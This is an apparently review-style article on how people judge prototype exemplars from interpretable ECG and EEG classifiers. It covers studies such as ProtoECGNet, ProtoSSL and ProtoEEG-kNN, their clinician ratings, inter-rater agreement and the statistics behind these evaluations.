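Suppose a classifier labels a new ECG as complete right bundle branch block and cites a training ECG with the same label. The exemplar's QRS complex lasts 138 milliseconds, and leads I and V6 have wide S waves. But V1 starts with a small downward deflection instead of the usual small peak, and then has one tall peak. This can happen when a patient with the block has also had a heart attack in the wall between the lower chambers, because the damaged muscle no longer produces the first peak. The trace is clean, and the highlighted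 window contains one complete beat.

The exemplar meets the label criterion because a cardiologist reading it blind would still diagnose the block from the QRS width and the S waves. She gives it a 5 for clarity. It also meets the location criterion because the highlight covers the whole QRS complex, which is the part she marks.

She gives it 2 for representativeness, because it lacks the best-known sign of the condition. Her answer on match quality depends on the new patient. If the new ECG has the ordinary double peak in V1, the two recordings differ in the lead she checks first, and she answers "no". If the new patient has had a similar heart attack, she answers "yes", and this exemplar is more convincing than a textbook case.

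The developers should probably keep the exemplar, because it covers "block with an old heart attack" on the coverage list, and make sure that another exemplar shows the ordinary form. A single average score would have been fairly good, so the developers wouldn't have known that anything was missing.

If the QRS lasted 114 milliseconds and V1 had a perfect double peak, the exemplar would look more typical but have the wrong label, because the block would be incomplete. At 100 samples per second, the same complex could measure 110 or 120 milliseconds, depending on where the samples fell.

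### Davoodi's tests on photographs

Davoodi and colleagues objected that researchers had mostly assumed, without checking, that people could understand part prototypes. They trained six part-prototype networks, and a seventh method that extracts image patches without classifying, on three sets of photographs, one of birds, one of cars, and one of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the results. For the tests of prototypes and matches, workers first had to get seven practice comparisons right, and two of every ten comparisons in the main task were hidden attention checks.

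To test the prototypes alone, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers two marked patches from different methods and asked which better showed relevant, identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. To test matches, they showed workers two pairs, each with a prototype and the region it had matched in a new photograph, and asked which pair's regions were closer in concept. They ran both tests twice, first as a forced choice and then with "both" and "none" as extra options.

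In the last test, workers guessed which class the network had chosen for a photograph. They saw the ten prototypes that had matched the photograph most strongly, along with their relative scores, with numbers in place of class names. The results below cover the six networks and use the versions with "both" and "none" where they exist.

| Network | Prototypes acceptable | Matches acceptable | Network's answer guessed correctly |
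|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The most important result for anyone reviewing ECGs is the gap between the first two columns. Almost all of TesNet's prototypes looked sensible on their own, but workers accepted fewer than half of its matches, and no other network did better. High representativeness scores are therefore weak evidence that users will find the matches convincing.

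ProtoPNet won 64.5% of its forced comparisons on match quality, but workers accepted only 40.4% of its matches when they could reject both options. A choice between A and B needs a "neither" option, because without one the better of two bad explanations looks like a success.

The high scores for guessing the answer are less impressive than they look because the workers could see each prototype's class number and score, so they could often find the answer by adding up the scores without looking at the pictures. The test does show whether people can follow the final sum. ProtoPool did badly on it because its prototypes belong to several classes at once, and Song and colleagues cite this result against sharing prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues also limited the test to photographs for which the top ten prototypes alone gave the same answer as the full network. On the bird photographs, this was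 true of only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions.

They chose yes-or-no and side-by-side answers because people use fine rating scales differently when they haven't agreed on what each point means. This is a fair criticism of 1-to-5 scores, although a written description of each point should help. With yes-or-no answers, however, a barely acceptable exemplar counts the same as a perfect one.

Adapting the wording for ECGs took more than changing the subject. Davoodi and colleagues chose subjects that anyone would recognise, and their workers didn't have to tell one bird species from another. A patch showing a bird's head counted as good because it showed part of a bird. The equivalent question for an ECG would be whether the highlight contains a heartbeat, which is no use to a cardiologist. Song and colleagues asked medical students with ECG training whether the exemplar was a good example of the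 predicted diagnosis.

Small changes in the question can reverse the result. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, showed 15 people prototypes from ten classes of everyday objects and asked whether each was useful for identifying its class. They found that 20% of ProtoTree's prototypes scored 100% for usefulness, compared with 27% of ProtoPNet's, whereas Davoodi's workers had put ProtoTree far ahead. ProtoTree uses a decision tree whose early prototypes don't belong to any one class, so a patch can clearly show part of an object and still not help identify the class.

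Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also asked whether each prototype was redundant, but the answers were hard to interpret. People often marked meaningless prototypes as "not redundant", which was true but made them look distinctive. Reviewers should judge redundancy only for exemplars they have already accepted.

### How far experts agree with each other

An exemplar can't reliably score higher than the experts' agreement allows. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

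κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The intensive-care EEGs used by Barnett and colleagues had labels from 124 raters at 18 centres, who chose among six classes. On average, two raters gave the same label 52% of the time (κ = 0.42). These figures imply a chance agreement of about 17%, roughly what two people guessing among six equally common classes would reach. Raters agreed with the majority label 65% of the time (κ = 0.61).

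This 65% is a practical ceiling on how often a single reviewer will agree with an exemplar's label. If every exemplar carried the majority label and was as hard to read as the average sample, the reviewer would still reject about a third of the labels, and the developers might blame the model. Barnett and colleagues' minimum of 20 votes per exemplar makes the majority more reliable but doesn't guarantee that it is large. If 13 of 20 experts chose "seizure", the sample would qualify even though seven chose something else.

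In the IED data that Tang and colleagues used, the eight annotators disagreed on 80.68% of the samples. This figure can't be compared directly with 52% agreement, because one dissenting vote out of eight is enough for a sample to count as a disagreement. If all samples were equally hard and each annotator independently gave the right answer 81% of the time, the eight would be unanimous on only about 19% of samples, which matches the data. Two such annotators would agree with each other about 70% of the time. Real samples vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that fairly good readers can produce a high disagreement rate by this measure.

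Kappa can also be low when raters often agree. The seven students who judged ECG exemplars for Song and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.29, although their actual agreement works out at roughly 75%. They answered "yes" about three-quarters of the time, so any two of them would often have agreed by chance. In the EEG data, kappa was higher but agreement was only 52%. A review should therefore report both percentage agreement and kappa.

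Disagreement also affects which cases make a fair test of match quality. When Tang and colleagues had experts rank EEG matches, they used only samples in which at least six of the eight annotators had seen an IED. Otherwise, some experts would have had to match a spike they couldn't see. But a clinician is most likely to want help with the doubtful samples, and results from clear ones may not apply to them.

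### Automated stand-ins

Expert time is expensive, so developers would like to score their exemplars automatically, but a classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether its exemplars are meaningful. Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet classified their seven animal groups with about 88% accuracy using one prototype per group, although the prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched. This can happen because a classifier only needs a new photograph to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if it is far from all of them.

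*Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) proposes three kinds of automated measure and uses them to compare its prototype network with four others. All the data are images, mostly of everyday objects, birds and handwritten digits. The only medical dataset contains photographs of skin lesions.

Perceptual similarity is the most direct of these measures. A program passes the new image and the exemplar through a network already trained on photographs and compares the network's internal responses to the two. Earlier researchers designed such measures to match people's judgments of how alike two photographs look. Kim and Ha's exemplars were on average 17% closer to the new image by these measures than those of the best competing network.

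There is little reason to trust the same measure on a picture of an ECG. An ST elevation of 0.1 millivolts can matter to a diagnosis but is only one millimetre high on standard paper, while the grid and the spacing of the beats fill most of the picture. On a spectrogram, moving a call slightly to the right changes only when it happens, while moving it up by the same distance changes its pitch and perhaps the species it suggests. There is no reason to expect a measure built for photographs to treat the two shifts differently.

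The withheld-subclass test seems more promising. Kim and Ha trained networks to sort images into 20 broad groups, such as trees, without using labels for the five finer classes in each group, such as oak and pine. They then checked whether the exemplar belonged to the same finer class as the new image. The classes matched for 39.9% of images with their network and 19.5% with the best competitor.

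Kim and Ha compare these results with a chance level of 1%, the expected score from picking at random among all 100 classes. A stricter baseline is 20%, the expected score of a network that always finds the right group and then picks at random among the group's five classes. Against this baseline, the competitor shows no sign of matching anything finer than the group, and Kim and Ha's network scores about twice the 20% baseline.

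The idea could transfer to ECGs without much work. Developers could train a model on the label "bundle branch block", withhold whether each block was left or right, and count how often the exemplar's block was on the same side as the input's. This would need no new labels. It would test whether the model captures a difference that cardiologists care about, but not whether an individual match would convince anyone.

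The third measure estimates how much information about the new image the exemplar preserves, and it can contradict the first. When Kim and Ha removed two of the terms from their training loss, the exemplars became less similar to the new images on the perceptual measures, but their information score rose from 0.121 to 0.149. Whether a developer kept those terms would therefore depend on which score they relied on. Kim and Ha acknowledge that human judgments would have been the ideal test and that they used these measures instead.

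Barnett and colleagues used a measure that suits EEG better. They checked whether samples with similar embeddings also had similar labels, using both the majority label and the full distribution of the raters' votes. The second version accounts for expert disagreement, so a sample that divided the raters should lie near others that divided them in the same way. Like the subclass test, both versions compare labels rather than waveforms, so they can't rule out a match based on an artefact.

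## Asking clinicians to rate ECG exemplars

A developer can't tell from labels and distances alone whether a doctor would accept an ECG exemplar. Sethi and colleagues therefore asked two physicians to score every exemplar in ProtoECGNet, and Song and colleagues asked seven medical students to judge the exemplars of two competing models. Both groups approved of most exemplars, but the students preferred those of the less accurate model.

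Sethi and colleagues describe two earlier prototype networks for ECGs, ProSeNet (2019) and PahNet (2024), as classifying rhythms from one or two leads and giving each recording a single label. ProSeNet's ECG inputs are single heartbeats. PahNet has no projection step, so a doctor can't look up the ECG behind one of its prototypes. ProtoECGNet reads all 12 leads and can give one ECG several of 71 labels, which is closer to how a cardiologist reads a printout.

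### Three groups of diagnoses

Sethi and colleagues built a separate network, or branch, for each of the three groups into which the physicians had sorted the labels.

| Group | Labels | Examples | What the exemplar shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | Atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter, pacemaker rhythm | The whole ten-second ECG, with lead II highlighted |
| Waveform shape | 52 | Infarctions, bundle branch blocks, ST elevation | 0.94 seconds in all 12 leads |
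| Whole record | 3 | Normal ECG, electrolyte disturbance, the effect of the heart drug digitalis | The whole ten-second ECG |

Some diagnoses could fit in two groups. First-degree AV block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers, is in the rhythm group, while "prolonged PR interval", the finding that defines it, is in the shape group. The model can therefore show a ten-second ECG for one label and a window of less than a second for the other, even though both describe the same slow conduction. Sethi and colleagues accept that a fixed grouping simplifies such cases.

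The software highlights lead II only to guide the reader, but the network's rhythm branch compares whole recordings across all 12 leads. In one example, the classifier labels ECG 449 as atrial flutter, a fast circular rhythm in the upper chambers, and cites ECG 10895. Lead II is a sensible place for a cardiologist to compare the two, but the similarity may have come from other leads.

Sethi and colleagues train the three branches separately, then freeze them and train one final layer on the similarity scores from all three. This layer can use a rhythm prototype as evidence for an infarction, although training penalises weights that connect a prototype to a diagnosis other than its own. A display that shows only the predicted diagnosis's prototypes may therefore leave out part of the calculation.

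### How exact the 0.94-second window is

The highlight for a waveform shape does come from the network, but signal from well outside the window can also affect the match. In a standard ResNet18, the type of network that Sethi and colleagues adapted, one position in the grid can depend on 435 input samples, or 4.35 seconds at 100 samples per second. The three neighbouring positions in the window can together depend on almost five seconds.

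Samples near the centre usually count for much more than those at the edges, so the highlight is probably in roughly the right place. Song and colleagues still object that ProtoECGNet does not account for this spread, which could mislead readers about what the network used.

ProtoSSL cuts the ECG into one-second windows before encoding it. The windows start half a second apart, which makes 19 in ten seconds, and each gets its own embedding. The score for a match therefore depends only on the second the software highlights. But the network can't compare the timing of beats in different windows, so it can recognise a rhythm problem only if one second of signal is enough to show it.

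### Keeping related diagnoses close together

Heart attacks in neighbouring parts of the heart can produce similar ECGs, and many patients have several related labels. The usual diversity loss pushes all prototypes apart regardless. Sethi and colleagues therefore added a co-occurrence loss, which they call a contrastive loss:

Co = −½ · ( Σ C·S / Σ C − Σ (1 − C)·S / Σ (1 − C) )

The sums run over all pairs of prototypes, and S is the similarity between the two vectors. C measures how often their diagnoses occur together. It is the number of training ECGs with both diagnoses divided by the number with at least one. If 300 ECGs have the first diagnosis, 200 have the second and 100 have both, C is 100/400, or 0.25.

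Both fractions are average similarities. The first gives more weight to pairs of diagnoses that often occur together, and the second to pairs that rarely do. Training raises the first and lowers the second. The loss therefore pulls two prototypes together if their C is above the average for all pairs, and pushes them apart if it is below. Most pairs of diagnoses rarely occur together, so a C of 0.25 should be well above average.

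Two prototypes of the same diagnosis have a C of 1, so they are pulled together most strongly. This could reduce coverage, because prototypes that are close together may repeat the same form of a condition. The diversity loss pushes prototypes apart, and Sethi and colleagues balance the two effects by tuning their weights. They also warn that the co-occurrence counts come from a single dataset and may reflect its quirks. If one hospital happens to see two unrelated conditions in the same patients, the prototypes for those conditions will move closer together for no medical reason.

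### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

The complete classifier reached an AUROC of 0.9248, averaged over the 71 labels, compared with 0.9219 for the best conventional network that Sethi and colleagues trained. They used 1D encoders, which treat the ECG as parallel signals, and 2D encoders, which treat it as an image with one row per lead. Both 2D rows below are compared with the same conventional network.

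| Model, trained on all 71 labels | Conventional network | Prototypes, no co-occurrence loss | Prototypes with co-occurrence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D, whole prototypes | 0.9219 | 0.8462 | 0.8794 |
| 2D, part prototypes | 0.9060 | 0.9031 | 0.9137 |
| 2D, whole prototypes | 0.9060 | 0.8719 | 0.8983 |
| Three branches combined | not tested with the same final layer | 0.9010 | 0.9248 |

A lead of 0.0029 without confidence intervals is too small to show an improvement, and it comes from comparing three networks with one. Sethi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on the same data, in which a single conventional network scored 0.925 and a combination of several scored 0.929. These results suggest that the full system gives up little or no accuracy, but its 1D network lost more than 0.04 when it had to use prototypes.

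The co-occurrence loss appears to help in every row, but some of the improvement may come from tuning. Sethi and colleagues ran 1,000 trials to tune the loss weights for the models with it, but reused the weights from Barnett and colleagues' EEG classifier for the models without it. When they trained the rhythm and shape branches only on each branch's own labels, the gain was about 0.003 in each.

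### Two physicians' scores

A cardiologist and an internist then scored the exemplars from 1 to 5. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Reviewer | Representativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 4.29 (4.22 to 4.35) | 4.48 (4.42 to 4.54) |
| Internist | 3.59 (3.52 to 3.66) | 4.73 (4.69 to 4.77) |

These are good scores, and the signals were evidently easy to read. But the intervals are narrow because each physician scored many exemplars, and they can give a false impression of certainty. If a reviewer's scores typically vary by about one point, an interval of plus or minus 0.07 requires nearly 800 exemplars. The interval shows how precisely Sethi and colleagues measured this internist's average, but not how close another internist's average would be.

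For that purpose, the sample is two physicians, whose average ratings for representativeness differ by 0.70, about ten times the margin of error on either average. If the two were a random draw from all physicians, the estimate for physicians in general would be 3.94, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 8.4, which is wider than the rating scale.

The internist gave the higher score for clarity, so harsher marking alone doesn't explain the difference. A specialist may accept an uncommon form of a diagnosis as a good example when a generalist would expect the textbook form. This is a guess, because there was only one reviewer from each specialty, and two cardiologists might have disagreed just as much.

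An average can also hide bad exemplars. If 82% of the exemplars had scored 5 and 18% had scored 1, the average would have been 4.28, almost exactly the cardiologist's average. Someone approving the system would need to know which exemplars scored poorly and which diagnoses they represent, but Sethi and colleagues report only overall averages.

The averages also exclude an unreported number of mislabelled ECGs. If one exemplar in twenty were mislabelled and scored 1, including them would lower the cardiologist's average from 4.29 to 4.13, below the reported interval.

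The physicians saw no test ECGs, so even a score of 5 doesn't mean that an exemplar resembles the ECG of any patient for whom the classifier would cite it.

The review also had no comparison set. Projection always selects an ECG that already has the right label, and a randomly chosen ECG with that label might also score around 4. Without such ECGs in the review, it is hard to tell how much the training contributed to the scores. Adding them would have been easy, since the reviewers wouldn't need to know which ECGs the model had chosen.

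### Learning the prototypes before the diagnoses

Song and colleagues did compare two ways of learning prototypes. ProtoECGNet ties every prototype to a diagnosis from the start, so a hospital that wants to predict something else has to train new prototypes on plenty of labelled ECGs. ProtoSSL learns 1,000 prototypes first and assigns diagnoses to them afterwards.

The first stage uses about 8.1 million ECGs from 1.6 million patients in the Harvard-Emory ECG Database, without their labels. The network scores each ECG against all 1,000 prototypes, and a small second network condenses the scores into a list of 500 numbers, z. Training then takes two ECGs from the same patient, with lists z and z′, and minimises

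−log( e^(sim(z, z′)/τ) / Σ e^(sim(z, zₙ)/τ) )

The sum runs over all the other ECGs in the batch, including the patient's own second one, and the constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest ones. The loss is small when a patient's two ECGs have similar scores and other patients' ECGs have different ones. The prototypes therefore have to respond to patterns that persist from one recording to the next, such as a bundle branch block. They might also respond to a patient's build or the position of the heart in the chest, since these persist too. A second term pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour.

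The next stage matches prototypes to diagnoses. For every possible pair, the software calculates how well the prototype separates ECGs with the diagnosis from those without it:

q = (average score with the diagnosis − average score without it) / spread

The spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. A prototype that averages 0.60 on right bundle branch blocks and 0.30 on everything else, with a spread of 0.15, has a q of 2. One that averages 0.90 and 0.87 with the same spread has a q of 0.2, because it responds to nearly every ECG.

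A standard algorithm then finds the assignment with the highest total q, using each prototype no more than once. Choosing the pair with the highest q first can give a lower total. Suppose prototype A has a q of 2.0 for left bundle branch block and 1.9 for right, while prototype B has 1.5 and 0.2. Assigning A to left and B to right gives a total of 2.2, but swapping them gives 3.4. Once every diagnosis has its prototypes, the software projects them onto labelled ECGs and fits the final weights, much as in other prototype networks.

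The algorithm must give every diagnosis its full quota of prototypes, even if none of them suits it. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the algorithm can avoid poor fits by leaving most prototypes unused. On PTB-XL, however, it must assign 14 prototypes to each of 71 labels, which leaves only six of the 1,000 unused. Projection still guarantees an exemplar with the right label, but that ECG may show the diagnosis only weakly.

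Some evidence suggests that the prototypes capture real diagnostic patterns. Song and colleagues assigned prototypes to diagnoses separately on three ECG datasets, and prototype 394 was matched to right bundle branch block in all three. They then searched the original 8.1 million ECGs, ignoring the labels, for the one closest to prototype 394, and it showed right bundle branch block. They note that this is a single case, though the three datasets also shared many prototypes for other diagnoses.

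ProtoSSL helps most when labels are scarce. With only 273 labelled ECGs from PTB-XL, it reached an AUROC of 0.752, while a prototype network trained from scratch on the same ECGs reached 0.618. With all 17,418 training ECGs, the network trained from scratch did better, scoring 0.900 to ProtoSSL's 0.881. Training ProtoSSL's encoder and prototypes further on the labels raised its AUROC to 0.911. A conventional network with the same type of encoder scored 0.922.

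### Seven students and 20 ECGs

The students were in their fourth and final year at one US medical school. They compared ProtoSSL, without the further training, with the network that learned its prototypes from scratch. The second network follows ProtoECGNet's design but has only one branch, which uses one-second windows for every diagnosis, so its ratings don't directly apply to ProtoECGNet.

Song and colleagues chose 20 test ECGs, five each for anterior infarction, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block and premature ventricular contraction (an early beat that starts in the lower chambers). Each ECG had one dominant abnormality and no other potentially confusing findings. For each ECG, the students first saw the two models' exemplars and said whether each was a good example of the predicted diagnosis. Then they saw each exemplar beside the test ECG and said whether the two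 matched convincingly.

The models appeared as A and B, in an order randomized for each case, and the students didn't know which was which. They could see each model's similarity score but were told to judge the waveforms instead.

| | ProtoSSL | Prototypes learned from labels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars accepted | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25.0 points (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Matches accepted | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15.0 points (5.0 to 25.0) |
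| AUROC on PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.900 | −0.019 |

When the students compared the matches directly, they preferred ProtoSSL's 45.7% of the time and the rival's 25.7%. They answered "both" 24.3% of the time and "neither" 4.3%. ProtoSSL's match was therefore preferred more often than the rival's, but in fewer than half of the comparisons.

For one anterior infarction, the students' answers to the two questions favored different methods. All seven accepted ProtoSSL's exemplar, which had clearer ST elevation, as a good example of the diagnosis, and five accepted the rival's. But all seven accepted the rival's match with the test ECG, and six accepted ProtoSSL's. So two students found the rival's match convincing even though they didn't consider its exemplar a good example of the diagnosis.

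Song and colleagues report p = 0.0156 for both differences in acceptance, using an exact two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the two models for each student, ranks these differences by size, and compares the ranks that favour one model with those that favour the other. If the models were equal, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so seven students would give 2⁷, or 128, equally likely patterns. In the two most extreme patterns, all seven students favour the same model, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or 0.0156.

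The result means that every student accepted more exemplars and more matches from ProtoSSL than from the rival. It would have been the same if each student had favoured ProtoSSL by a single ECG. The confidence intervals indicate how large the advantage was, but they are wide.

Both the test and the intervals account for differences between students, but they treat the 20 ECGs as fixed. A model may cite the same exemplar for several patients with the same diagnosis. If the rival had cited one poor exemplar for all five patients in a group, and every student had rejected it each time, its acceptance rate would have dropped by 25 percentage points, as much as the whole observed difference. A study with more diagnoses, or a count of the different exemplars used, would show whether a few poor exemplars caused the difference.

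### Why the less accurate model did better

Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours whatever separates one diagnosis from another, even if the exemplar isn't typical. Learning from unlabelled ECGs may instead favour patterns that recur across many recordings, which students recognise as good examples. This is plausible, but ProtoSSL also learned from 8.1 million more ECGs, and the extra data may explain why its exemplars were better, rather than the missing labels.

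Song and colleagues had a model they could have used to distinguish between the two explanations. It used labels to learn its prototypes from the same 8.1 million ECGs, but they compared only its accuracy and didn't show its exemplars to the students.

The choice of reviewers could also matter. Song and colleagues note that final-year students may be especially likely to favour clear, standard examples. Experienced cardiologists might have accepted more of the rival's exemplars, just as the cardiologist in the ProtoECGNet review scored representativeness higher than the internist did.

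The version of ProtoSSL with further training scored 0.911, higher than either model in the study, but the students didn't rate its exemplars. Nobody yet knows whether they would have accepted 91% of them or closer to 66%, so the study doesn't establish that models with better exemplars are always less accurate.

### Only correct predictions

Song and colleagues used only ECGs that both models had labelled correctly. This kept diagnostic errors from affecting the exemplar ratings but, as they acknowledge, it probably made the exemplars look better than they would in everyday use.

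The excluded cases are the ones where a doctor most needs to notice an error. Suppose a classifier labels a patient's ECG as left bundle branch block when the wide QRS complexes come from a pacemaker. It will still cite a real example of left bundle branch block, because projection replaces each prototype with a training example from its class. The example works as a warning if doctors reject the match, but if they accept it as readily as the matches for correct predictions, it gives them another reason to believe the wrong label.

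An acceptance rate of 82.9% on correct predictions fits either possibility. Developers should therefore report separate rates for correct and incorrect predictions, because the gap between them would be more informative than either rate alone. The reviewers would need to judge the match without knowing the true diagnosis, or they might reject an exemplar simply because the prediction is wrong.

The study also leaves out rhythm diagnoses, for which one-second windows are a poor fit, and ECGs with several abnormalities. Such ECGs are common in practice and make it harder to tell which finding produced the match.

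### Editing an ECG until the answer changes

Even when a prototype convincingly matches a patient's ECG, the reader still has to work out which feature produced the match. A counterfactual, an altered version of the patient's ECG that would get a different label, can help narrow this down. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* describes how to build one from prototypes, which are 27 real ECGs, three to seven for each of five broad classes. A separate, conventional network makes the diagnosis without using the prototypes.

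To show what would make the classifier label a normal ECG as an infarction, the software takes the infarction prototype closest to the patient's ECG. It stretches or squeezes each beat until the R peaks, the tips of the QRS spikes, line up. It then copies about a tenth of the prototype into the patient's ECG, where the two differ most, and runs the classifier again. If the label hasn't changed to infarction, it copies more.

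This method has an advantage over an ordinary exemplar because running the classifier again shows whether the change is enough to alter the answer. But the change is rarely small. The software replaced 78% of the signal on average and still produced the intended label only 81% of the time. It succeeded in 98.9% of attempts to produce an infarction but 13.2% of attempts to produce hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Only 23 ECGs with hypertrophy and no other label had passed the filter for choosing prototypes. Skipping the alignment raised the success rate to 100%, with 80% of the signal replaced.

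A cardiologist can't infer from a change to more than three-quarters of an ECG that the classifier relies on the ST segment. The developers also partly determine where the changes occur, since their software gives differences near the R peaks double weight when selecting what to copy. Both source ECGs are real, but the ECG pieced together from them was not produced by any heart.

The developers interviewed three practitioners with between 3 and more than 40 years of experience reading ECGs. The practitioners expected an infarction counterfactual to change the leads that face the damaged part of the heart, and were concerned when one changed chest leads that didn't fit any known infarct location. At other times, an unexpected highlight drew their attention to a subtle feature they might have missed. *UniCoMTE* (2025) took a more structured approach, using a questionnaire in which medical experts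 rated ECG counterfactuals, including how far each one made the diagnostic criteria more apparent. In analyzing the unhelpful counterfactuals, it stresses the need for reliable training data.

All three practitioners interviewed preferred a single counterfactual, with the important parts highlighted, over several at once. They also wanted to choose the alternative diagnosis themselves. This complicates the case for always showing the closest exemplar from the runner-up class. The extra exemplar gives a busy doctor more to read, so it may work better if the doctor opens it only when in doubt.

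One of the three thought that how much detail to give depends on where the doctor works. On a general ward, a single representative beat would be enough for non-urgent cases. An emergency department needs a brief reason why the ECG isn't normal, so that staff can quickly decide whom to treat first. A specialist clinic has time for several counterfactuals, which could help separate subtypes of the same disease.

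## Asking neurologists which EEG is the better match

In the ECG studies, reviewers judged one or two exemplars at a time. Tang and colleagues gave EEG specialists four EEGs to rank, one of them picked at random from EEGs with the right label. The specialists preferred the random EEG to the exemplar from a standard prototype network, even though that network was nearly as accurate as the best one in the study.

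### Where the spike is

*ProtoEEGNet*, the early prototype network for IEDs, compares whole EEGs because the location of a discharge matters as well as its shape. Its input has 37 channels with 128 voltage readings each. The encoder turns this into a single list of 128 numbers, which the network compares with its prototypes.

This didn't reduce accuracy. ProtoEEGNet had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.855 for SpikeNet, the conventional network that supplied its encoder. But none of the 128 numbers belongs to a particular channel, so the similarity score can't show where the match is. If the network matches a spike over the left temple to an exemplar with a spike over the right, a neurologist can see that the sides differ, but she can't tell whether the network failed to detect the difference or detected it and gave more weight to something else.

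The developers also acknowledge that some EEGs may have no good match among the prototypes. Their main paper reports no expert ratings of the exemplars.

### How ProtoEEG-kNN compares two EEGs

Tang and colleagues keep the channels separate in their newer model, ProtoEEG-kNN. They started from SpikeNet's encoder too, but changed it so that no step combines different channels. Each channel gets its own embedding, and the model compares it with the same channel of a training EEG in four ways:

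- the cosine between the two embeddings;
- the range from the lowest to the highest voltage, which reflects the height of the waves;
- the variance, which separates erratic activity from a flat background;
- the frequency content, which reflects how sharp and how rhythmic the waves are.

Tang and colleagues chose the last three with advice from experts. They left out the mean and median because these reveal little about shape. The formula for the range is

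s = 1 − |R(new) − R(training)| / (Rmax − Rmin)

where R is the range of one channel, and Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest ranges in the training data. The variance works the same way. For frequency content, the model measures the strength of each frequency in both traces and divides a constant by the distance between the two sets of values.

One extreme recording can make the similarity scores from the range comparison too high. If the ranges in the training data run from 0 to 1,000 microvolts, a wave of 200 microvolts scores 0.9 against a wave of 100, although it is twice as tall.

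The three added measures also miss some things a neurologist would check. They stay the same when a trace is turned upside down or played backwards, so they can't distinguish a positive spike from a negative one, or a slow wave before the spike from one after it. Both differences matter under the IED criteria, but the model can detect them only through the embedding, which people can't read.

The similarity for a channel is a weighted average of the four comparisons. The model learns the weights during training, with a penalty for relying mainly on the embedding.

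The channels don't all count equally. To weight them, the software blanks every channel but one, runs SpikeNet's original classifier on what remains, and repeats this for each channel. It then divides each channel's score by the total. The similarity between two EEGs is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₃₇s₃₇

where w is the weight of a channel and s is its similarity. Suppose SpikeNet gives 0.9 to one channel with a clear spike and 0.05 to each of the other 36. The total is 2.7, so the spike's channel gets a weight of 0.33, about 12 times an equal share. The 36 quiet channels still carry two-thirds of the weight between them. The display shows the weights as bars beside the traces and as a coloured map of the scalp, so a neurologist can check whether the model is concentrating on the right area.

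The weights come only from the new EEG, which could cause some poor matches. If the new EEG has a spike over the left temple and the training EEG has spikes all over the head, most of the extra spikes fall in channels with low weights. The two EEGs could then score as similar, even though focal discharges (those from one area) and generalised ones often point to different kinds of epilepsy.

### From a prototype bank to every training case

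Tang and colleagues first train an ordinary prototype network, which they call EEG-ProtoPNet, with losses adapted to the eight experts' votes. The separation loss increases with the difference in vote counts, so it is larger for a match between an EEG with eight votes and one with none than for a match between one with eight and one with seven.

Tang and colleagues multiply the clustering loss by the share of experts who saw an IED because, they explain, good matches matter more for EEGs with an IED than for those without. This makes the loss zero for an EEG in which no expert saw an IED, so it does not bring that EEG close to a suitable exemplar. But a neurologist who suspects that the model has missed a spike would want good exemplars for a "no IED" prediction too.

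After training, they switch from prototypes to the ten nearest of the 12,411 training EEGs. They chose ten because it gave higher accuracy on validation data than 5, 15 or 20. Classifying the 1,937 test EEGs this way took about six seconds instead of two. No patient has EEGs in both the training and test sets, so in these tests the exemplar always comes from a different patient.

### Five experts and 500 rankings

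The reviewers were four board-certified neurologists with 2, 12, 15 and 16 years of practice, and a doctor completing a fellowship in EEG and clinical neurophysiology. Tang and colleagues showed them 100 reference EEGs from the test set, all clear cases with at least six votes for an IED. For each reference, the reviewers ranked four candidate EEGs by how similar they were to it.

Three of the candidates were the closest matches found by ProtoEEG-kNN, EEG-ProtoPNet and Deep kNN. Deep kNN is an earlier nearest-neighbour method for medical images, which Tang and colleagues applied to SpikeNet's embeddings. The fourth was a randomly chosen EEG with the same label as the reference. The experts didn't know which method had chosen each candidate, and the candidates' order changed each time.

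| Source of the candidate | Ranked first | Plackett-Luce weight (95% interval) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% | 0.462 (0.427 to 0.501) | 81.15% | 0.876 |
| Deep kNN | 37.0% | 0.333 (0.298 to 0.368) | 77.16% | 0.805 |
| Random EEG, same label | 10.4% | 0.128 (0.111 to 0.144) | not a model | not a model |
| EEG-ProtoPNet | 5.2% | 0.078 (0.065 to 0.088) | 80.24% | 0.866 |

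Five experts each ranked 100 sets, giving 500 rankings. They put ProtoEEG-kNN's match first in 237 of them, Deep kNN's in 185, the random EEG in 52 and EEG-ProtoPNet's exemplar in 26. If they had ranked the candidates at random, each would have come first about 125 times.

### Reading the Plackett-Luce weights

The Plackett-Luce model uses each expert's full ranking, not just the first place, by treating it as a series of choices. The expert picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the probability of picking a candidate is its weight divided by the total weight of the candidates still available.

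For example, the probability that an expert ranks the candidates in the same order as the table is

0.462 × 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.128 + 0.078) × 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.078) = 0.18

If all four candidates were equally good, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of only 0.04.

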